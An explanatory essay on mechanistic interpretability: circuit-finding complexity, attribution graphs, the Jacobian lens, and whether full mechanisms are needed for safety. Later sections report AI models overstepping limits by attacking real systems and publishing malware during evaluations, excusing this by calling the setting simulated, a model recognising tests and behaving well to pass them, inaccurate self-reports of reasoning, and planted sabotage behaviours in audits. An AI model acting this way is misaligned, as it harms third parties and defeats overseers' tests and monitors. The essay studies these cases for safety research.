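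Suppose a model has memorised 1,000 people's birthdays, which are spread randomly over the year. Specifying one day out of 365 takes about 8.5 bits, so specifying all the birthdays takes about 8,500 bits. Any explanation that predicts the model's answer for each person has to contain about that much information.

The mechanism a model uses to retrieve a birthday could be much simpler than the list of birthdays it has memorised. If the same attention heads always move the person's name to the end of the question and the same layer looks up the date, a few sentences can describe the process for everyone. That description would explain how the model recalls a birthday, but not why it gives 3 May for one person and 9 June for another.

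Failing to find a short explanation is only weak evidence that none exists, because no general method can prove that a given description is the shortest possible. The MLP layer in modular addition looked like a list of 3,481 cases, one for each pair of numbers modulo 59, until Yip and colleagues recognised that it approximates an integral.

### Explanations that people cannot read

One response is to stop requiring that people can understand the explanation. The Alignment Research Center's *Competing with sampling*, which describes the organisation's theoretical work in 2025, assumes that a full explanation of a network could be as large as the network and just as incomprehensible to people. An algorithm would use the explanation to estimate something about the network, such as how often it produces a dangerous output.

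Running a network on random inputs and counting how often an output occurs is a poor way to estimate its probability when the output is rare. Suppose an output is dangerous only if three independent conditions hold, each with a probability of one in a million. The probability that all three hold is one in 10<sup>18</sup>, so finding one example would take about 10<sup>18</sup> random inputs. Someone who knew that the conditions were independent could estimate each probability separately, using about three million inputs in total, and multiply the results.

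The center therefore proposes to judge explanations by comparing them with random sampling. The average of *N* random runs has an expected squared error equal to the variance of the network's output divided by *N*. The *matching sampling principle* is the conjecture that every network has an explanation, no longer than roughly the network itself, that lets an algorithm match or beat this error in the time the runs take. The algorithm has to reason from the network's structure instead of generalising from examples. According to *Low probability estimation*, a talk on this research, the principle could provide a formal definition of mechanistic interpretability.

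An explanation could state the average without explaining it, like a lookup table with one row. The Alignment Research Center prevents this by requiring the same explanation to work for a randomly chosen question from a large set. Its definition still lacks a formal account of what makes an algorithm "mechanistic".

The principle also allows for behaviour that has no pattern. A function might have 100 binary inputs but depend only on the first ten, and happen to output 1 for 49 per cent of their 1,024 combinations. A good explanation would include the fact that the other 90 inputs do not matter, which reduces 2<sup>100</sup> cases to 1,024. It would not have to explain the 49 per cent, which is an accident, and the algorithm could find that figure by checking the 1,024 cases.

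So far, the best results are for networks that have not learned anything, so they test the mathematics but do not yet explain any learned behaviour. The Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* describes an algorithm that estimates the average output of a network with random weights without running it. The algorithm approximates the distribution of activations in each layer from that of the layer before. For networks with four hidden layers of 256 neurons, it was more accurate than sampling across a very wide range of computing budgets, and it sometimes needed less than a hundredth of the computation. The method relies on the activations staying close to a bell curve. Training can create departures from that curve that matter a great deal, and the Alignment Research Center does not yet have a way to specify which ones the algorithm should track.

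### How hard it is to find a small circuit

Even when a short explanation exists, finding it may take too long. Most circuit-finding methods look for a small set of parts that reproduces a behaviour, but "small" can mean several things. Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026), in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, illustrate this with a network that has two binary inputs, *x*<sub>1</sub> and *x*<sub>2</sub>, and six parts:

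- Part 1 outputs *x*<sub>2</sub>.
- Parts 2 and 3 both output *x*<sub>1</sub>.
- Parts 4 and 5 both output *x*<sub>1</sub> XOR *x*<sub>2</sub>.
- Part 6 always outputs 0.

The network combines all six outputs with XOR. Identical values cancel, so the result is always *x*<sub>2</sub>. Several circuits give the same result, and each is minimal in a different sense:

| Type of circuit | Requirement | Example |
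|---|---|---|
| Quasi-minimal | At least one part is essential | Parts 1 to 5 |
| Locally minimal | Removing any single part breaks the circuit | Parts 1, 2 and 3 |
| Subset-minimal | Removing any part or group of parts breaks the circuit | Parts 2 and 4 |
| Smallest | No working circuit has fewer parts | Part 1 |

A method that removes one part at a time could stop at parts 1, 2 and 3, even though parts 2 and 3 cancel and could be removed together. The circuit made of parts 2 and 4 has no unnecessary parts, but it gives the impression that the network combines two signals to compute *x*<sub>2</sub>, when part 1 simply copies it.

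Circuits that meet stricter definitions of minimality generally take more work to find. For a network with 1,000 parts, finding a quasi-minimal circuit takes about ten checks of whether a smaller circuit still works, while finding a locally minimal one can take up to about a million. Each check can also be slow. Hadad and colleagues used verification software to prove that circuits in vision models matched the full model over a continuous range of inputs, not only on sampled images. Circuits found by sampling could stop matching the model after tiny changes to the input.

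Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2025) proved in *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability* that finding a circuit below a given size that reproduces an MLP's output on even one input is NP-hard. No method can solve every case in a time that grows only as a fixed power of the network's size, unless P = NP, which most computer scientists doubt. The problem is harder still if the circuit must work on every input. Using shallow networks does not remove the difficulty, and the researchers also ruled out several kinds of efficient approximation. Quasi-minimal circuits for a single input, however, are easy to find.

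Adolfi and colleagues note that a popular automatic method, which goes through components one at a time and removes each one whose removal barely changes the behaviour, is well suited to finding quasi-minimal circuits. Because the method is fast, it is unlikely to solve the harder problems in general. This may help to explain why some published circuits contain parts they do not need.

NP-hardness describes only the worst case. Any fast method will fail on some networks, but those may be nothing like the ones that training produces. Scheduling problems are often NP-hard too, and software still solves many large ones that come up in practice. Adolfi and colleagues prove that the search for a circuit that works on one input can be translated into a standard logic problem, which existing software is good at solving. The same translation does not work for circuits that have to be right on every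 input.

Adolfi and colleagues accept that trained networks might have a structure that makes circuits easier to find, but they think the evidence so far suggests they don't, because existing methods often find unfaithful or unnecessarily large circuits. This evidence is not very strong, since those methods could fail for other reasons, such as a poor choice of ablation. The proofs also concern a general search through a network's neurons. Nanda and colleagues found the clock algorithm by recognising waves in the weights, and a researcher with a good guess about the algorithm only has to check it. Checking can also take a lot of computation, but it doesn't require searching through every possible circuit.

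## How much of a large model has been explained, and how much is enough

No fast method can find the smallest circuit in every network, but researchers can still try to explain how a large model reached a single answer. In March 2025, a team at Anthropic published a method for doing this and applied it to Claude 3.5 Haiku, then a commercial model. The method marks where the resulting explanation is incomplete.

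### Tracing one answer

*Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) begins by building a *replacement model*, in which features stand in for the neurons of the MLP layers. The features come from a *cross-layer transcoder*, a relative of the sparse autoencoder that learns to reproduce what the MLP layers add to the residual stream. The researchers then take one prompt and work through these steps:

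1. Run the original model and record its attention patterns and the output of every MLP layer.
2. Run the replacement model on the same prompt, holding the attention patterns at their recorded values.
3. Wherever the features' combined output differs from the recorded MLP output, add the difference back as an *error node*. The replacement model now gives exactly the same answer as the original.
4. Calculate how much each active feature contributes directly to each later one. With attention fixed, this is the first feature's activation multiplied by a constant.
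5. Draw the contributions as arrows from the words of the prompt, through the features, to the answer, and delete those that hardly affect it. The result is an *attribution graph*.

An error node has outgoing arrows but no incoming ones, so the graph shows the effect of whatever the features missed, but not where that missing part came from. The graph also doesn't show why the attention heads attended where they did, because the second step takes the attention patterns as given.

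These omissions are large. When Ameisen and colleagues ran a replacement for a smaller, 18-layer model without adding the errors back, its top prediction matched the original's only about half the time. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) applied the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku and estimated that the graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts tried. The published examples come from that quarter, and even those graphs capture only a small fraction of what the model was doing.

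One of the successes concerns the sum 36 + 59, where the graph contains two routes to the answer. Features on one route estimate the total at about 92. Features on the other deal only with the last digits, and respond when a number ending in 6 is added to a number ending in 9, which gives a total ending in 5. The answer is 95, the nearest number to 92 that ends in 5. The last-digit features are also active in text that contains no written sum, such as a citation in which the year of publication depends on the volume number.

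When the researchers asked the model how it had got 95, it described the method taught in schools of adding 6 and 9, carrying the 1, then adding the tens. The graph contains no carrying step. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues suggest that the model learned to describe addition from explanations that people had written, and learned to perform addition separately, because that helped it predict text. A model's description of its own method is another output with its own mechanism, so it can describe a valid way to do arithmetic that is not the way the model used.

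### Reading concepts without tracing the circuit

Anthropic's more recent work gives up the full route from prompt to answer and looks for the concepts a model is using along the way. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026) introduces the *Jacobian lens*, which finds, for each token in the vocabulary, the direction in the residual stream that makes the model more likely to produce that token now or later. For layer ℓ, the researchers calculate

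*J*<sub>ℓ</sub> = average of ∂*h*<sub>final, *t*′</sub> / ∂*h*<sub>ℓ, *t*</sub>,

where *h*<sub>ℓ, *t*</sub> is the running sum at that layer and position *t*, and *t*′ is the same position or a later one. The derivative measures how much a small change at layer ℓ would alter the final running sum. Averaging over a thousand prompts removes effects that are peculiar to one of them. Multiplying an activation by *J*<sub>ℓ</sub> and applying the model's usual output step then gives a ranked list of words.

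Claude answers 8 when given the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is". The word "spider" is in neither the prompt nor the answer, but it appears in the lens partway through the layers. According to Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026), replacing the "spider" direction with the "ant" direction changes the answer to 6. Replacing "France" with "China" in the same way changes Claude's answers about the country's capital, language, continent and currency, so at least four later computations use the same representation.

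Anthropic's researchers use the term *J-space* for combinations of a few of the directions that the lens finds. They compare it to the "global workspace" that some neuroscientists think makes information available throughout the brain. The J-space accounts for at most 10 per cent of the variation in activations at any layer, but some abilities depend on it almost completely. When the researchers removed its most active contents, Claude could still write fluently and extract facts from a passage, but its multi-step reasoning fell to near zero.

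To test whether the J-space has a special role, researchers split the model's representation of each concept into a part inside the J-space and a part outside it. The inside part carried only 6 to 7 per cent of the variation. The researchers then asked the model to think of an item in a category and name it, and tried to swap that item for another. Swapping the inside part put the new item among the model's five most likely answers in 59 per cent of trials, compared with 5 per cent for the much larger outside part.

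This is good causal evidence about what passes through the J-space, but it is still far from a mechanism. *Verbalizable Representations* lists the main gaps. It does not explain what causes a concept to enter the J-space. The lens produces a list of words without the relations between them, so "spider", "legs" and "eight" could belong to many different thoughts. It can name only concepts that correspond to a single token, and the researchers cannot make sense of some of its readouts, especially in the first third of the layers. They also cannot tell in advance which tasks will use the J-space. Swapping "Spanish" for "French" in the J-space makes Claude name the wrong language for a passage, but Claude still continues the passage in good Spanish when asked.

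Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, describe an improved version, the J++ lens. They noticed that some positions in the text add a lot of noise to the average, so they sorted activations into clusters, fitted a separate matrix to each cluster and learned how much weight to give each matrix. In practice, the weighting mostly discards the bad clusters. The new lens finds intermediate steps of reasoning more reliably, but it doesn't show how those steps arise.

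### What a percentage would measure

According to Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026), Jacob Hilton estimated that researchers understand less than 0.01 per cent of how leading models work, and complained that Cammarata's essay gave the public an unrealistic picture of the field. The figure has no unit, and the percentage depends heavily on which unit is chosen.

One way to measure how much of a model has been explained is to count its labelled parts. Neuronpedia's *The Residual Stream* (2026) announced in November that the site, a public catalogue of model internals, held 8.6 million neurons from nine models and 1.3 million explanations from its users. If every explanation covered a different neuron, 15 per cent of the neurons would have one. But some neurons may have several explanations, some explanations will be wrong, and even a perfect list would omit the connections between neurons.

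Measuring progress by the share of activation variance explained also gives odd results. The J-space accounts for less than a tenth of the variance, but nearly all of the multi-step reasoning that Anthropic tested depends on it. Measuring the share of behaviours explained would require a list of everything a model can do, which nobody has.

A more principled method is to replace the model with the explanation and measure how well the explanation predicts text. The percentage explained still depends on the scale used to measure it, as it does for sparse autoencoders. An explanation could recover a large share of the loss even if it predicts text only as well as a model trained with 0.01 per cent of the original's computation.

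A figure for how much of a model has been explained is more useful when it is tied to a purpose. Wiblin, introducing a July 2025 interview with Neel Nanda, suggested that detecting 90 per cent of a model's concepts 90 per cent of the time should be enough to muddle through if other safety techniques fill the gaps. That would be a reasonable target for a monitor if its misses were random, because it would have many chances to detect a plan with many steps. But if the monitor always missed the same tenth of concepts, a plan that relied on one of them could go undetected however many steps it took.

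### A logged incident with an uncertain cause

In 2026 Anthropic had to explain real behaviour that it had not planted or predicted. Its models had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems in four incidents during cybersecurity evaluations. The instructions said the models had no internet access, but a configuration error had left them connected. Anthropic changed its mind about the cause, even though it had the models themselves and transcripts of their actions and accompanying written reasoning.

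On 30 July, Anthropic said the models seemed to have attacked real targets because they believed the targets were part of a simulation. It withdrew this explanation in September, saying it should not have made such strong claims about the models' beliefs based only on the models' own statements. It now attributes the incidents to recklessness in pursuing the task and to biased reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence in whatever way justifies continuing.

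The most serious case involved Claude Mythos 5, which published a malicious software package on a public site. In its written reasoning, the model repeatedly called the internet a simulation. Anthropic's researchers later showed separate copies of the model each piece of evidence from the incident on its own, and the copies judged 79 per cent of it to come from real systems. During the incident, the model had clearly judged the systems to be real in about 1 per cent of its steps. Mythos 5 could evidently recognise evidence of real systems when it saw that evidence without the preceding context.

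The researchers also paused the transcript at many points and asked the model whether it might be affecting real systems. Shortly after committing to its plan, the model acknowledged that it might in up to 88 per cent of its answers. The figure later fell almost to zero, then partly recovered when the system condensed the transcript to save space. The model acknowledged possible harm 13 per cent of the time in one version of the question, but 27 per cent of the time when the researchers promised that no operator would see the reply. These answers cannot all be reliable reports of one stable belief.

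Rerunning the models from edited transcripts gave better evidence about causes, because it tested what would have changed their actions. For Mythos 5 the table covers the point where it committed to its plan, and for Claude Opus 4.7 it covers an incident in which the model attacked a real company with nearly the same name as its fictional target:

| Model | Change to the transcript | Reruns that went ahead |
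|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | None | About 45% |
| Mythos 5 | Hints that the systems are real | About 45% |
| Mythos 5 | A plain statement that the systems are real | 0% by the original route |
| Opus 4.7 | None | 69% |
| Opus 4.7 | A record showing that the company is real | 67% |
| Opus 4.7 | A notice that access is not permitted | 23%, nearly all only reading data |
| Opus 4.7 | A direct prohibition from the operator | 0% |

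With the hints, the share of Mythos 5 reruns that mentioned a possibly real target rose from 11 to 88 per cent, but the share that went ahead hardly changed. This is hard to reconcile with the original explanation that a mistaken belief caused the actions. Opus 4.7 had already written that its target was real, and information about permission changed its behaviour. The two models did similar things for apparently different reasons, which a log of their actions would not have shown.

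A further test suggests that the models' own recent activity matters. Mythos 5 stopped in 90 per cent of reruns when a reminder to stay within the task came immediately before the next step, and in 40 per cent when the same reminder came three steps earlier.

Evidence from inside the network was the weakest. Anthropic used *natural language autoencoders*, which translate activations into short written descriptions. In 44 of the 234 steps where Mythos 5 explicitly called its surroundings simulated, the descriptions suggested that the surroundings were real. The model may have represented a doubt that it did not write down, but autoencoders can produce false descriptions, and Anthropic treats the result as inconclusive. Other descriptions showed the model building a justification for continuing, which may just be an accurate summary of the text it was writing.

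Anthropic says it trusts written reasoning and follow-up answers most, because researchers have the most experience with them. The addition example and the company's own retraction are reasons for caution about that ranking. The reruns are also limited, because they start from transcripts that already contain the model's earlier misconduct, and other language models graded many of the results. Even taken at face value, they support only an account of which circumstances alter the behaviour. "Biased reasoning" describes a pattern in that behaviour, and nobody has identified the internal parts that produce it.

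### Looking for the cause in training

Anthropic also asked why training had produced a model that reasoned like this, but found no definitive cause. Milder forms of biased reasoning occurred in training, such as deciding that a forbidden shortcut was acceptable because the tests would not check for it. These did not become more common as training went on, so training did not seem to be rewarding them consistently. In about 0.025 per cent of Mythos 5's training episodes, the model excused reckless or dishonest acts by reasoning that the setting was simulated. It was right about the setting, which may have made it too ready to reach the same conclusion elsewhere.

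The most informative evidence came from a training experiment. When training Mythos 5, Anthropic had left out some exercises that rewarded a model for accepting that a task was impossible, partly because it suspected that they made models lazy. Its researchers later resumed training from a copy saved midway through, using a wider range of such exercises. In simulated tests scored from 1 to 10, where 10 is the most biased, the midway copy averaged about 5.2, the finished Mythos 5 averaged 4.1, and the version trained with more of the exercises averaged 2.8.

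Leaving out the exercises therefore probably made the problem worse, and Anthropic now calls the decision a mistake. But the midway copy was already biased, and the experiment does not explain how that happened. An engineer can use the result to train a better model without knowing where the bias came from.

### Whether to aim for full mechanisms

Some researchers think the search for complete mechanisms was misguided from the start. In AI Frontiers' *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (2025), Dan Hendrycks and Laura Hiscott argue that neural networks are complex systems, like the weather, which meteorologists forecast without tracking every molecule. A leading model's weights take up terabytes, and the model would not need to be so large if a paragraph could capture what they do. A shorter description has to leave things out, and these tend to be the unusual cases,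 where many of the dangers lie.

This is a strong argument against a short explanation of a whole model, but a weaker one against short explanations of particular behaviours. A few sentences can describe how an induction head continues a repeated phrase, even in a model with billions of weights. The weather comparison also supports the argument less than it seems to, since forecasters rely on physical laws that connect the behaviour of air to smaller-scale processes.

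Hendrycks and Hiscott also argue from the field's record. They cite a DeepMind study of Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model, in which researchers spent months identifying a group of components involved in one task. Those components became less effective when the format of the task changed slightly, so the explanation was incomplete. Hendrycks and Hiscott say the returns from a decade of research are roughly nonexistent, and recommend working from the top down. They prefer representation engineering, in which researchers look for patterns across many neurons that correspond to a concept such as honesty, then strengthen or weaken those patterns.

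By the end of 2025, some leading practitioners had reached a similar conclusion about priorities, though not about the value of past work. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, Nanda, Engels and colleagues (2025) announced that Google DeepMind's interpretability team had moved away from trying to reverse-engineer whole networks. They were disappointed with the field's progress, including their own, and most existing methods struggled with the long, multi-step tasks that models now perform. They proposed judging research by *proxy tasks*, measurable problems on current models that stand in for problems expected on future ones.

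They reached this view partly through their work on sparse autoencoders in 2024. They had tracked how accurately the autoencoders reconstructed activations, but did not know how much a given improvement mattered. They learned more from testing their prediction that a classifier built from a few autoencoder features would cope better with unfamiliar text than an ordinary one, which turned out to be mostly false. They don't rule out the ambitious approach succeeding with more time, but they want its supporters to show progress on tasks as well.

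Anthropic's interpretability team has also changed direction. Its main focus had historically been to understand the mechanisms of neural networks fully, but it now gives more weight to work that could improve safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months (Lindsey, *Interpretability team priorities update*, 3 December 2026). One reason is the demand for investigations like the one above. Another is that written reasoning is becoming a less useful guide, because Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out the steps. This makes evidence from inside the model more urgent and leaves less time to wait for a complete explanation.

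Leo Gao, who did early work on sparse autoencoders at OpenAI, has defended the original goal. *Scalable End-to-End Interpretability* presents his *Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* as the main alternative to the pragmatic approach, and describes its aim as fully understanding networks from the bottom up. Gao supports this aim despite having agreed in 2024 that nobody understood how neural networks work, as quoted in *Do experts understand what's going on inside AIs?* from If Anyone Builds It.

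The usual case for persisting, as Shallow Review's *Reverse engineering* summarises it, is that someone who knows a model's mechanism could predict its behaviour in untested situations, change its goals safely and audit it with high confidence. Testing a model in known situations gives less assurance about its behaviour in new ones.

Others worry that practical targets harm research. *The pragmatic interpretability trap* includes the objection that interpretability methods now have to beat simpler techniques that never look inside the model, so work survives because it scores well, not because it produces understanding. In the discussion of *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, one commenter argued that Newton and Darwin could not have said in advance what their theories would be good for. Another replied that most progress comes from small steps. Both may be right, since a field can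 divide its effort. It is less clear whether the practical work can do without explanations.

### Steering without a full explanation

The pragmatists' favourite example concerns Claude Sonnet 4.5. When Anthropic ran its existing alignment tests on it, the rate of misaligned behaviour had fallen to 0 per cent. The model had become better at recognising tests and was choosing the most ethical option to pass them. When researchers subtracted a direction associated with recognising tests from the model's activations, the rate rose to about 8 per cent. They had found the direction using a single pair of contrasting prompts, and sparse autoencoders did no better. Nanda, Engels and colleagues conclude that partial understanding was enough.

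It was enough to show that the score of 0 could not be trusted. Whether 8 per cent is closer to the model's behaviour outside tests depends on why the score changed. Subtracting the direction may have stopped the model from recognising the test, or it may have disturbed the model's judgement in some other way. The DeepMind researchers describe ruling out such side effects as a core difficulty. The practical result therefore depends on explaining the change in score, which requires much less than a full account of the model.

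Mechanistic knowledge can also make steering more effective. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026) reported in May that a feature's connections to later parts of the network predict whether changing it will steer the model's behaviour. The J-space work used a partial explanation to design a new kind of training. If a model reasons with representations of things it might say, training it on what it would say if interrupted should also change how it reasons without interruption. The researchers trained a model to state ethical principles when interrupted and asked to reflect. Its behaviour improved in uninterrupted conversations, where words such as "honest" and "integrity" now appeared in the lens. Removing those representations largely reversed the improvement.

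Prediction and steering can replace a fuller explanation when someone needs a particular result in conditions like those already tested. Researchers didn't need to know why the reminder worked to stop Mythos 5 in 90 per cent of reruns. But that result gave no sign that the effect would fade within three steps, which they discovered only by trying it. A good explanation would help researchers decide where to look for such failures, though it would still need testing, as the Chinchilla study shows.

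### Audits with planted behaviours

To test whether partial understanding is enough to catch a misaligned model, researchers train an unwanted goal or habit into a model and see whether others can find it. In 2025, Marks and colleagues trained a model to exploit the biases of the automatic system that scored its answers. Four teams who did not know this tried to discover what was wrong. Three succeeded, using sparse autoencoders, behavioural tests and searches of the training data. The fourth team could only converse with the model and did not find the problem. The successful teams had the training data as well as the weights, so the result does not show how much interpretability contributed.

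More recent methods have also done well. Anthropic's researchers applied the Jacobian lens to a model trained to write subtly sabotaged code. The model's output looked unremarkable on ordinary coding requests, but the lens showed "fake", "secretly", "deliberately" and "fraud" at the start of its response. No similar words appeared in an unmodified version of the model. In November 2026, Shone and Dunlap's neuron descriptions helped an auditor find behaviours that further training had hidden. The researchers did not have to trace the full mechanism in either case, so these results are the best evidence that incomplete methods can be useful for safety.

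Such successes might not carry over to new cases. Auditors in these experiments usually know that there is something to find, whereas an auditor of a new model must also decide whether anything is wrong. The planted goal tends to be a single idea that can be put into words, which suits a method that produces words. Auditors can also often compare the model with an unmodified version. An auditor looking for a habit that developed gradually throughout training might have none of these advantages. *Verbalizable Representations* raises the possibility that a heavily reinforced misbehaviour could become automatic and bypass the J-space, as writing Spanish does, and it does not claim that monitoring the J-space is sufficient.

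Nanda, Engels and colleagues acknowledge a related danger in their own approach. A lie detector that reacts only when a model writes that it ought to lie could score perfectly on a benchmark yet miss real deception. Something similar happened when Anthropic ran one of its monitors on the Mythos 5 transcript. The monitor flagged about 1 per cent of the model's actions, apparently because the written reasoning led it to treat everything as simulated. It flagged about 50 per cent when the reasoning was removed.

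Anthropic's audits before release had given no warning of misconduct this severe. They had never included a cybersecurity exercise with mixed signs of simulation and reality and no legitimate solution. The company has now built one, and Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in 82 per cent of runs, compared with 31 per cent for Claude Opus 5 and 33 per cent for Claude Mythos 5.1. The newer models did so only after stating that their surroundings were fake. They were correct, so the exercise cannot establish how often they would judge real systems to be fake and act on that judgement.
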